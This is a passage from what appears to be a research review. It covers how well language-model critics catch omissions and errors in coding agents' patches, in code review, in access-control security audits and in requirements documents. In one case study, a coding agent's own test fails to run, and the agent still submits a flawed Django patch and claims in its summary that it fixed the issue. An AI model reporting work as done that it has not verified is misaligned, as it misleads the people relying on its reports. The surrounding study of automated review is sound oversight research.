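In the main set of 154 traces, 101 submissions were defective, 76 of them because of omissions. The agents had only 12 turns per task, which may have left more work unfinished. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 5 spent all 12 turns reading and searching.

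The study cannot show whether critics miss omissions more often than errors. Only ten patches in the first two sets were regressions, which is too few for a comparison. Most reported recall figures cover all defective submissions together, and the omission label also covers behaviour that is missing because a line is wrong. All the defective patches that changed any code were in Python.

To control what was missing, Guo and colleagues also made 34 cases by deleting one essential piece from a correct reference patch. Nine lacked an import that the code used, ten kept an interface but lacked its implementation, and 15 lacked a branch that the program could run without. The missing branches are the hardest to notice because the remaining syntax doesn't show that anything is missing.

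### The patch that accepts the integer 1

The Django patch with the overly permissive guard, mentioned earlier, responds to an issue about `isnull` lookups, which select database records by whether a field is empty. The issue asked Django to reject non-boolean values in them. GPT-5.4 added a guard on `self.rhs`, the value supplied by the caller:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
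```

The guard rejects a string such as "yes" but accepts the integer 1. Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, and `in` compares values by equality, so `1 in (True, False)` is true. An official test that expects an exception therefore still fails. Checking the type with `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)` would fix the guard, so the labelling rule counts the flaw as an error.

The agent had written its own test, which supplied the integer 1 and expected an exception. Running that test would have exposed the flaw, but the agent's attempts to run it failed for technical reasons. The agent then submitted the patch and claimed in its summary that it had fixed the issue.

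Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, voted five times on this patch with each of several kinds of evidence. All five votes accepted the patch when the model saw only the issue and the code change. With the full trace, the majority verdict was "uncertain". All five votes rejected the patch when the model saw organised notes, and all five did so when it saw the official test result. The notes included a remark that testing membership in a tuple of booleans can give surprising results for 0 and 1.

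Llama's correct rejection here is weak evidence that it understood the flaw, because with the same kind of notes it also rejected about 76 percent of the acceptable patches in the main set.

### Recall by what the critic sees

Critics that saw only the patch missed most omissions. Guo and colleagues used 32 Django traces to design their experiments, and Llama accepted all nine that had omissions. They report that GPT-4.1 caught 0.27 of omissions, which doesn't match any whole number out of nine but would fit 3 of the 11 defective submissions in that set. The critics rejected almost no correct submissions, because they accepted almost everything. Nine cases from a single project are too few to estimate recall precisely.

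Llama often accepted even empty patches, which change no code. In the two sets that contain only correct and empty patches, it accepted 64 of the 137 empty ones. GPT-4.1 abstained on 126 of them.

Even with the full trace, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of the omissions, and none of the six critics achieved its best balance of recall and over-rejection that way. A trace contains many plausible steps, and the critic still has to work out which behaviour none of them covered.

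The next kind of evidence consisted of notes organising the trace into changed code, requirements and possible gaps, none of which were independently checked. Guo and colleagues compared these notes with official test results on the 122 traces they had not used for design, 90 defective and 32 acceptable.

| Critic | Recall, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Recall, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
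|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With unchecked notes, recall minus over-rejection ranged from −0.05 to 0.10. The notes made critics more suspicious but not much better at telling defective patches from acceptable ones, partly because many of the warnings also apply to good work. For example, the notes on a correct PHP patch included a warning that it modified test files. Larger models were not consistently better. Llama had far higher recall than Qwen3 235B, but only because it rejected more of both the defective and the acceptable patches.

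The official test results almost give the critic the answer, since the same tests determine the label. In their published prompt, Guo and colleagues even tell the critic to reject a patch if the relevant tests failed. These columns therefore measure whether a model can read a decisive result and act on it, and Guo and colleagues present them as an upper bound. Some models could not do even this reliably. In an audit of 198 wrongful rejections by Qwen-2.5 72B, 173 contradicted the evidence they cited, for example by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act on a decisive test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

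In a separate experiment on the 15 synthetic patches with a deleted branch, telling the critics exactly what was missing raised Llama's recall from 0.07 to 1.00 and GPT-4.1's from 0.53 to 1.00. A control with an empty section in place of this information showed that the format alone did not cause the gain.

All 15 patches were defective, however, so this condition has no over-rejection rate, and a critic that believed any note would also score 1.00. A fuller test would attach false claims of a missing item to correct patches. The result still fits the witness argument, because the critics could take a missing item into account once someone else had found it. With automatically generated notes, they caught missing imports but only 0.27 of the deleted branches.

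### Newer critics and critics with tools

Guo and colleagues chose weak critics on purpose, to see whether weak models can review strong agents. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested stronger ones on patches from 35 agent configurations for 250 SWE-bench issues. The critics saw the issue and the patch, and the official tests again supplied the labels. The figures are medians across the agents:

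| Critic | Recall | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.60 | 0.22 |

These critics could tell good patches from bad ones to some degree without running any code, which Llama could not do on the nine Django omissions. But even GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 percent of a typical agent's failed patches. Li does not separate omissions from errors, so we cannot tell from the table which kind of flaw the critics missed.

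Critics' recall was also lower for patches written by more capable agents. On the same tasks, an agent's success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with how often critics accepted its failed patches. If the association holds for future, more capable agents, a critic that stays the same will miss a larger share of their failures. Giving critics the agent's final message raised or lowered the false acceptance rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so confident summaries do not explain why critics accepted failed patches.

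Some of the pass/fail labels may be wrong. Li had GPT-5.5 examine 175 patches that at least two critics had accepted but that failed the tests. GPT-5.5 saw the reference fix and the tests, and disputed 41 of the failures. In 18 of those, it judged that the tests might require more than the issue stated. A critic given only the issue and the patch is not told about such a requirement. Still, adjusting for disputed labels lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false acceptance rate only from 36.7 to 34.3 percent.

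A critic that can read the repository and the tests but cannot run them can still have low recall. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, gave critics search and reading tools and the text of the tests for 64 defective and 64 acceptable patches. GLM-5, an open model, had an F1 score of 0.256 for rejecting defective patches. On a balanced set, that score implies a recall between about 0.15 and 0.29.

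The researchers then added software that blocked a verdict until the critic had recorded an analysis of each sampled test, citing a line of code. GLM-5's F1 rose to 0.543. Rejecting every patch would have scored 0.667, so F1 alone is a poor measure of the critic's judgement. But accuracy also rose by eight percentage points, equivalent to a gain of 0.16 in recall minus over-rejection, so the critic had become better at telling good patches from bad ones as well as more inclined to reject patches.

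*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports strong results for a critic that explores the repository, but lists the critic's dependence on the fail-to-pass tests as a limitation. One of the critic's failures was assuming what a function did without tracing the execution path.

### A cascade of automatic checks

Someone reviewing a new patch normally has no official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a cascade that tries to produce grounded evidence, meaning evidence from a check run independently of the patch's author. It has four stages:

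1. If the submission contains no code change, the cascade rejects it.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that the code uses but never defines, the cascade rejects the patch.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test from the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. The cascade keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
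4. If no earlier stage has decided, Llama 3.1 8B reads the available evidence and votes five times. It can also abstain.

One Django task was about inconsistent permissions on uploaded files. The generated test checked for permission code 0644. It failed on the original code, which produced 0600, so the cascade kept the test. The patched code passed the test, and the cascade correctly accepted the patch.

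Static analysis rejects a patch for an error only if the patch caused it. Without this requirement, it would have rejected two correct patches in the design set because of problems that were already in the code.

On 121 traces not used to design the cascade, it had a recall of 0.76 and an over-rejection rate of 0.66. On the Gemini traces, the figures were 0.80 and 0.67. Recall includes empty submissions, which the first stage rejects without judgement. Excluding them lowers recall on the 121 traces to about 0.72, only slightly above the over-rejection rate.

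The first three stages of the cascade decided 36 of the 121 cases and left 85 to the last stage, Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. Across all the cases it decided, the cascade rejected 82% of the defective submissions and 84% of the acceptable ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which patches were good.

Weak official tests could make over-rejection look worse than it is, because a critic may be right to reject a patch that passes them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five previously passing patches from the top 30 agents was wrong. At that rate, about six of the 32 patches counted as acceptable here would be wrong. Even if the cascade had rejected all six, its over-rejection rate would still be 15 of 26, or 0.58.

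Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 as a critic with tools to read, search and run code. It decided 55 percent of cases in a set of 40 traces, and 36 percent of those decisions were wrong. On the same set, 46 percent of the cascade's decisions were wrong. But GPT-4.1 averaged fewer than one tool command per trace, so this is a poor test of what a critic can do by running programs.

### What a generated test proves

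A generated test that still fails after the patch can reveal an omission by identifying a specific behaviour the program lacks. A passing test shows only that the program has the behaviour it checks, so the patch may still omit something else. In another Django task, the generated test covered one of the required behaviours and passed on a patch that failed the official tests.

Generated tests were more reliable when they failed than when they passed. The patch was defective in 82% of cases where a generated test failed on the patched code, but acceptable in only 30% of cases where the test passed. The counts for each stage imply that these percentages represent 9 of 11 and 3 of 10 cases.

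But the two figures have different baselines. About 70 percent of the non-empty patches were defective, and a failing test raised the chance of a defect only from that level to 82 percent. A passing test left the chance that a patch was acceptable unchanged at about 30 percent. With only 11 cases, even the increase after a failing test could easily be luck, because a random draw of 11 patches would contain nine or more defective ones about three times in ten.

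A failing test can also be wrong if it requires behaviour that nobody asked for. The check on the original code cannot rule this out, because it shows only that the behaviour was absent before the patch. In a third Django task, the generated test failed on both the agent's patch and the official fix because it required more than the issue did.

A much larger study suggests that a pass can be the stronger evidence when the tests cover more. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had coding agents write test suites for 619 tasks and ran the suites on 82,579 patches, about a third of them correct. These are three of the results:

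| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

By these averages, and excluding runs without a clear result, a correct patch was about 4.4 times as likely as a wrong one to pass GPT-5.6 Sol's suite, while a wrong patch was only about 1.8 times as likely as a correct one to fail it. A likely explanation is that a single test checks little, so many incomplete patches pass it, while a whole suite catches more of them but is more likely to include an invented requirement. Whether a pass or a fail is more trustworthy therefore depends on how much the tests check and how often they include invented requirements.

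The same test suite can be too loose in one respect and too strict in another. In one issue, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and so accepted a patch labelled wrong. The issue does not mention address order, so that patch is wrong only by the standard of the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, and so rejected a correct patch.

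This test had failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. That is a stricter check than the one in the cascade, which has no reference fix. Lu and colleagues found that 59.3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's suites passed this check, but only 9.2 percent also gave the right verdict on every patch for their task.

### Whether review improves the patch

Some studies measure whether review leads to a better patch, without reporting recall. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, describe RETRACE, a system that infers from a patch what problem it seems to solve. The model does this without seeing the issue, which could bias it towards an overly generous reading of the patch. The system then compares the inferred problem with the real one, and anything found only in the real one may be missing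 from the fix.

On SWE-bench Verified, RETRACE raised the share of tasks solved from 56.2 to 63.2 percent with GPT-5 mini and from 75.8 to 79.4 percent with MiniMax-2.5. It also did better than having the model critique and revise its own patch with a similar amount of extra computation. The gains show that the whole procedure repaired more patches than it broke, but they don't measure the critic's recall or over-rejection rate. RETRACE also checks the agent's reasoning, so omissions may account for only part of the improvement.

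A small trial with newer models, *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), found no improvement from review. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed each other's patches for 12 issues. In the 40 runs that finished, 36 initial patches failed the hidden tests and four passed, and review and revision changed none of these results. But the reviewer had one turn and no tools, and for nine of the issues the models received only the title, which might not describe the behaviour that the hidden tests required. All 30 completed runs on those nine issues failed.

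## Recall by type of defect in code review and security audits

Tests can show that a patch fails without showing what kind of flaw is responsible. Code review benchmarks report recall for each category of flaw, but most of their categories contain both omissions and errors, which limits their use for comparing the two.

Early work on critics did not compare omissions with errors either. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), helped people find bugs in code and was trained partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. A summary can leave out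 a key fact, and someone can insert a bug by deleting a check, but the main results of both studies count all flaws together.

### Categories that mix omissions and errors

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) turned SWE-bench issues into a test of code review. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, gave that pull request to a critic, and checked whether any of the critic's comments identified the bug. On 174 hand-verified bugs, they compared a single pass with a loop that told the critic to look for bugs it had missed.

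| Critic | Recall | Comments judged to be noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 0.27 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, loop | 0.33 | 34% |
| GPT-5 mini, single pass | 0.18 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini, loop | 0.28 | 52% |

The loop found more bugs but doubled the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial. Recall covers only the one known bug in each pull request, so a comment that correctly reports another missing edge case counts as a valid suggestion but does not raise recall.

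Pereira and colleagues describe all four critics as effective on structural bugs and on bugs in interfaces, integration and systems. For bugs in requirements, features and functionality, they report only that GPT-5 mini hit a ceiling, as they also do for structural and interface bugs. But even the best critic's recall on structural bugs was at most 0.41, because it caught 57 bugs in total and 139 of the 174 bugs in the set (79.9 percent) are structural. The other categories share 35 bugs, too few to rank the categories.

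Even exact figures for each category would not separate omissions from errors, because the structural category includes both missing paths and incorrect logical expressions, and the requirements category includes missing features as well as wrong and superfluous ones.

The benchmark's method of tracing bugs also tends to exclude omissions. Pereira and colleagues ran `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed a line, on the lines that each fix removed, and discarded any bug that did not lead to exactly one pull request. A fix that only adds code removes no lines to trace, so the published procedure would discard the bug. Under the labelling rule, bugs with such fixes are the clearest omissions. Some omissions would survive, because putting an existing Python statement inside a new `if` block changes its indentation, which a diff records as one line removed and another added. But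 a second filter discarded issues that a language model classified as requests for new features, so missing features should be rare too.

A comparison of five models, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reports much larger differences between categories. It used 100 small code changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. These are the recall figures, in percent:

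| Category | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Minimax M2.7 | GLM-5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Architecture | 33.3 | 27.3 | 13.6 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| Logic | 24.5 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| Best practice | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Performance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

These differences do not match the distinction between omissions and errors. The planted bugs included errors, such as wrong comparison operators and hard-coded passwords, and omissions, such as missing null checks and rate limits. The performance bugs also included both kinds, and the models missed nearly all of each. Some programs queried the database once per item instead of once for all items (an error), and others ran a query without limiting the number of results (an omission).

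The gap between security and logic may instead arise because Kumar and colleagues combined planted bugs with real pull requests. Haiku had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs but 0.066 on the real pull requests, which were about 20 times as long. A category with many real pull requests would therefore have low recall whatever kind of flaw it contained. Four of the five models had the same recall on security, which would happen if they all found the planted flaws and missed the real ones.

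There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Kumar and colleagues report that combining Haiku's findings with Sonnet's lowered recall from 0.293 to 0.226, which is impossible if the combination keeps everything that either model found. One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, a company whose review tool supplied the prompt. The finding on performance also conflicts with that of Pereira and colleagues, whose critics did best on bugs that affected performance or reliability. The five-model comparison had only 16 performance samples, so neither result is a good guide to performance bugs in general.

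### A category for missing checks

MCR-Bench comes closer to isolating omissions, because one of its categories covers missing or insufficient checks. Zheng, Wang and colleagues built it from pull requests that had gone through several rounds of review (*From Static to Dynamic*, 2026). In each round, a critic had to list the defects and say whether each was new, still open or resolved. The table gives the seven models' average hit rate, or recall, for each type of defect.

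| Category | What it covers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Guards against unhandled states and errors | 0.558 |
| Formal documentation | Docstrings and type annotations | 0.513 |
| Logic | Algorithms, business rules and control flow | 0.499 |
| Interfaces | How components work together | 0.446 |
| Tests | Requests to add or improve tests | 0.409 |
| Organisation | Code that someone should move, split or merge | 0.391 |

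All seven models had a higher hit rate on checks than on logic, although the difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.002. This is the opposite of the result from answer keys, where models found wrong words more often than missing ones. But missing tests, which are also omissions, were among the defects models found least often.

However, a human reviewer may already have pointed out the missing checks, because the critics' input included the discussion from earlier rounds and Zheng and colleagues began scoring at the second round. The answer key also contains only defects that human reviewers raised. Zheng and colleagues excluded pull requests that were later found to have introduced a bug, which removed many of the cases in which every reviewer had missed something. The hit rates therefore show that models can recognise and track missing checks when the discussion contains clues, but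 not how often a model would be the first to notice one.

Four programmers sorted the models' misses by cause, and the results support this reading. The largest group, 25.1 percent, was unresolved defects that the model stopped mentioning in later rounds. Another 23.4 percent depended on effects in other files, and 22.3 percent required reasoning about the meaning of the code or its specification. In 15.2 percent, the model took a partial fix for a complete one and overlooked the cases the fix did not cover. Those misses most resemble the omissions in agents' patches, where some of the requested behaviour works and the rest is absent. In a further 6.5 percent, the model believed the developer's claims without checking the code.

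### Rejecting correct code

Critics also report omissions that do not exist. Zheng and colleagues attribute 27.8 percent of false reports in MCR-Bench to models presenting suggestions or speculation as defects. In an accept-or-reject task, the same habit leads critics to reject correct programs, as it did in Guo and colleagues' study, where critics rejected up to 86 percent of acceptable patches.

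Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied this failure on more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections. Each task came with a description, a correct solution and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each solution met its description, without running it. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest also asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. These are the results on HumanEval, one of the collections, converted to the measures used here:

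| Critic | Recall, verdict only | False alarm rate, verdict only | Recall, with explanation and fix | False alarm rate, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

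Recall was far higher than on agents' patches, probably because the programs are short and each comes with a description. But even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions. Asking for an explanation and a fix made this worse. GPT-4o's false alarm rate rose by 0.47, while its recall rose by only 0.02. The request itself seems to make a rejection more likely, since even the fullest prompt had the models give their verdict before writing the explanation.

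The rates depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), found that GPT-4o rejected 48 percent of HumanEval's correct solutions when asked only for a verdict, nearly twice the rate in the later study. With the fullest prompt, it rejected 89 percent. Jin and Chen then had it summarise what the description required and what the code did, and compare the two, and its rejections fell to 15 percent. But the study contained no buggy programs, so this prompt may also have made GPT-4o more willing to accept buggy ones.

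For the 2026 study, Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections:

| Reason given | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| The code violates a requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as using `<` where it needs `<=` | 13.2% |
| The model misread the description | 11.7% |
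| All other reasons, including unlikely edge cases, speed and style | 12.8% |

Invented requirements thus account for about one wrongful rejection in seven. These are false reports of omissions, because the program never needed what the model flagged as missing. The largest group mixes reports of wrong logic with reports of missing steps, so the full share of false omissions could be higher. Some of the rejections may also be reasonable, because a short description can have more than one sensible reading and, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, the correct solution may follow only one.

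The buggy solutions allow a limited comparison of omissions with errors. Their labels distinguish missing logic from superfluous logic and from misused operators, variables, values and functions. When models correctly rejected a program with missing logic, their explanations named that type of bug 81 percent of the time, the highest rate for any type. For superfluous logic, 55 percent of explanations named the wrong type.

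This measures diagnosis after a correct rejection, not recall. It may also reflect a tendency to describe any bug as something missing. A critic that always blamed missing logic would score 100 percent on that type and zero on the rest. In one example, a loop for counting digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model described the bug as missing logic, although the repair only changes a value.

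Jin and Chen reduced false alarms by running code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, the average false alarm rate fell from 0.55 to 0.16, while the share of buggy programs wrongly accepted rose slightly for most models. However, the collection's tests largely determine whether a program counts as correct, so this result is closer to an upper bound on the improvement, as with the official test results in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

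### Dangerous flows and absent permissions

The contrast is sharper in security, where some common flaws are visible as a dangerous path through the code and others consist of a check that nobody wrote. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm a missing check can do. In November 2025, a flaw in the programming interface of OpenReview, a peer-review platform, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The flaw was a case of broken access control, in which a program lets people read or change things they should not be able to.

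In an injection flaw, by contrast, text from a user reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, in a form that can alter the operation. This is dangerous in any application, so the makers of an analysis tool can write one rule for a whole programming language. The tool then traces whether user input reaches a query without passing through code that makes it safe.

No such rule can find the flaw in this function, a simplified version of an example from Duarte and colleagues:

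```python
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.get(invoice_id)
```

The first line ensures that the user has logged in. But nothing checks that the invoice belongs to the user's account, so anyone with a login can read any invoice. The same code would be correct in an application whose users share their invoices, so to recognise the omission, a critic has to work out from the rest of the application who is supposed to see what.

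Injection and access control flaws do not correspond exactly to errors and omissions. Some injection flaws arise because the code never cleans the input, and some access control flaws involve a check that tests the wrong thing. The more important difference is that a critic can recognize injection flaws from general knowledge of programming, while recognizing access control flaws requires knowing the application's own rules, which a critic can at best infer from its code.

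### Working through every route

ABSENTIA helps developers audit their own web applications. Its language model agents first identify the framework, the database and how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership or rank. They then write search patterns that locate every route (each kind of request the application answers) and the code, checks and database operations behind it.

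An agent next examines each route separately. It lists the properties that the route should guarantee, such as "only the account that owns an invoice can read it", and finds the code that enforces each one. It then tries to describe a request that violates the property but that the application would still accept. If it succeeds, the system reports the property, the relevant lines and the request. A final stage looks for flaws that arise only when two routes interact.

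To measure recall, Duarte and colleagues collected 30 publicly disclosed access control flaws from 25 open-source applications. They had the code from before and after each fix, so they could also check whether a tool stopped reporting a flaw once it was gone.

| Tool | Flaws reported, of 30 | Reported before the fix but not after |
|---|---|---|
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |
| Agent with the same model and no procedure | 3 | 3 |
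| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |

CodeQL and Semgrep are conventional analysers that apply rules written in advance. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings in these applications, but none identified a disclosed flaw. CodeQL, however, was one of only two tools that did better than ABSENTIA on the injection categories of a standard set of Java test programs. Those programs are synthetic, so recall on them is not comparable with recall on real applications, but the contrast is consistent with the limits of general rules.

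The agent without a procedure used the same model as ABSENTIA and still missed 27 flaws. It could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it considered the audit finished. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so it must have left many unread. Duarte and colleagues found that ABSENTIA had higher recall because it examined the routes one by one. Making the agent state a property and try to break it cut reports by about a third without lowering recall.

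This result supports the search argument, because the list of routes narrows the candidates. However, although ABSENTIA's map included the vulnerable route in 27 of the 30 cases, the agents failed to report the flaw in eight of those 27.

Many of the findings in the reports are also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an independent verifier, confirmed 51 percent of the findings. The false alarm rate for access control is unknown because nobody knows how many undisclosed flaws these applications contain. Results also vary between runs. Duarte and colleagues ran the eight smallest cases five times each. Average recall for a single run was 0.68, but only half of the flaws were found in all five runs.

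### Requiring proof that a check exists

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a language model may accept code that merely looks like a permission check. In its example, a business-intelligence platform lets users revoke access tokens, and the code checks for permission before deleting one. But the check treats whoever sent the request as the token's owner and never looks up the real owner, so every user passes. The labelling rule counts this defect as an error. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model for authorisation flaws in this code, it reported none, and when they asked what restricted the deletion, it cited the faulty check.

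The FLINT system starts from a general rule. If a request can determine which stored object the application reads or changes, a check must establish that the user is allowed to read or change that object. The check must concern the right user and object, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation.

In FLINT, a language model examines each endpoint, the function that handles a request. It lists the objects that the request can select, the operations the code performs on them, and the checks that seem to protect them. FLINT accepts the listed operations without proof, but a separate program, which does not use a language model, tests every claimed check. The program traces whether the values in the check come from the user's identity, the request or the stored object, and whether the check protects the operation on every path through the code. If no check passes, FLINT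 reports the operation. It can also return a lead when it can neither confirm nor refute a check.

In the token example, the program found that none of the values in the check came from the stored token, so it rejected the model's defence and reported the deletion.

Yang and colleagues tested FLINT on 69 endpoints, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. FLINT flagged 85.2 percent of the vulnerable versions, averaged over groups, compared with 46.7 percent for the same language model reading the same code on its own. They say that FLINT's most confident findings alone also did better than the model on both recall and false alarms. They then tried to fool FLINT with 2,926 invented claims about checks, and none led it to clear an operation they knew was unprotected. They also used FLINT to find 112 previously unknown flaws in open-source applications and reported all of them to the developers.

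The design favours recall. FLINT may raise a false alarm if the model lists an operation that needs no protection, but a check the model invents can hide a flaw only if it passes the tests. This suits security, where a missed flaw can do far more harm than an unnecessary report, though developers have to sort through the extra reports.

The unaided models found 3 of 30 flaws (10 percent) in whole applications in one study and 46.7 percent on selected endpoints in the other. The comparison is rough because the models and applications differ, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding where a check should be, and that a model does considerably better when it is given the relevant code.

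Both systems need a reference that can be recovered from code or from a general principle. Neighbouring code often provides one. If nine routes return only the records of the user's own account and a tenth returns any record, the tenth probably lacks a restriction. ABSENTIA can infer this because its agents examine how the application separates its users. If the developers forgot the restriction everywhere, there is no correct route to compare against, although FLINT's general rule would still flag the routes. Neither system can recover a policy if the code contains no evidence of it.

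## Missing requirements and missing detail in requirements documents

A critic of code can often infer a missing check from neighbouring routes or from a general rule. A requirements document has fewer such clues because it is where a project first writes down what people need. If the document omits something, the programmers may never build it. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that correcting a requirement costs about 8 times as much during design as during the requirements phase, and about 100 times as much during integration and testing.

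A requirements document can be incomplete because a requirement lacks detail or because a whole requirement is missing. Suppose the school from the earlier example commissions a system for exam results, and one requirement is "The system shall email students their results." That requirement gives no deadline and does not cover emails that fail to arrive. The document may also have no requirement about who may see a student's marks.

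Both flaws are omissions under the labelling rule, since the repair adds a condition in one case and a requirement in the other. But they are different tasks for a critic. Anyone who reads the sentence about emails carefully may wonder when the emails go out, whereas no sentence in the document would lead a reader to ask who may see the marks. A critic that judges requirements one at a time can find missing detail, but nothing prompts it to report a missing requirement.

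### Missing detail in single requirements

Shefa and colleagues tested only the first task. They took 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a robotic device that moves a mass between set positions on the International Space Station. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, judged each requirement separately, then agreed on a final verdict through discussion. They used criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), which include whether a requirement is complete, correct, necessary and unambiguous.

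Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged the same requirements, with 100 runs per model. Each model received definitions of the criteria and descriptions of the project and how people would use the device. Each run produced 117 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of nine possible labels on each of 13 requirements. The experts had found a flaw in 30 of these, or about 26 percent.

In the detailed results, Claude Opus 4.7, the best Anthropic model, detected 33 percent of the flaws and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the sound cases. GPT-5 detected 47 percent and wrongly flagged 24 percent. Recall minus the false alarm rate is almost the same for both, at 0.22 and 0.23, so GPT-5 found more flaws mainly because it flagged more requirements. The abstract lists a median of 47 percent detected and 11 percent wrongly flagged for the best Anthropic model, but in the detailed results the 47 percent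 is GPT-5's.

Shefa and colleagues published per-criterion results only for Opus 4.7. The counts of flawed requirements below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Criterion | Flawed requirements, of 13 | Median miss rate | Mean miss rate | Mean false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Correct | 9 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
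| Necessary | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Opus missed errors more often than omissions here, the reverse of the pattern in answer keys. Incorrect requirements, which misrepresent the need behind them, and unnecessary requirements are both errors under the labelling rule, because repairing them means changing or removing text. Opus missed nearly all of them. False alarms do not explain the difference. Using the mean rates, recall minus the false alarm rate is 0.28 for completeness and 0.09 for correctness.

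However, the comparison rests on very few flaws, and only two of the requirements were incomplete. Running a model 100 times on those two measures only how consistently it detects them. Opus found both in some runs and neither in others.

Shefa and colleagues suggest that some criteria are easier to judge because their flaws are visible in the text, such as a vague word or a missing qualifier. To judge whether a requirement is correct or necessary, a critic has to relate it to the purpose of the whole system. On this account, the difficulty depends more on whether the evidence is in the text than on whether the flaw is an omission or an error. Missing detail can be noticeable from the sentence alone, while a critic would have to compare a well-written requirement with the actual need to see that it specifies the wrong thing.

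The scoring could also explain this result. A model that found a problem the experts had labelled "incorrect" but reported it as "incomplete" received one miss and one false alarm. Shefa and colleagues did not score the models' explanations, so the results do not show how often this happened. The experts also judged nine of the 13 requirements incorrect, although independent developers had produced working designs from the set these requirements came from. Opus may have applied the criterion less strictly than the experts did.

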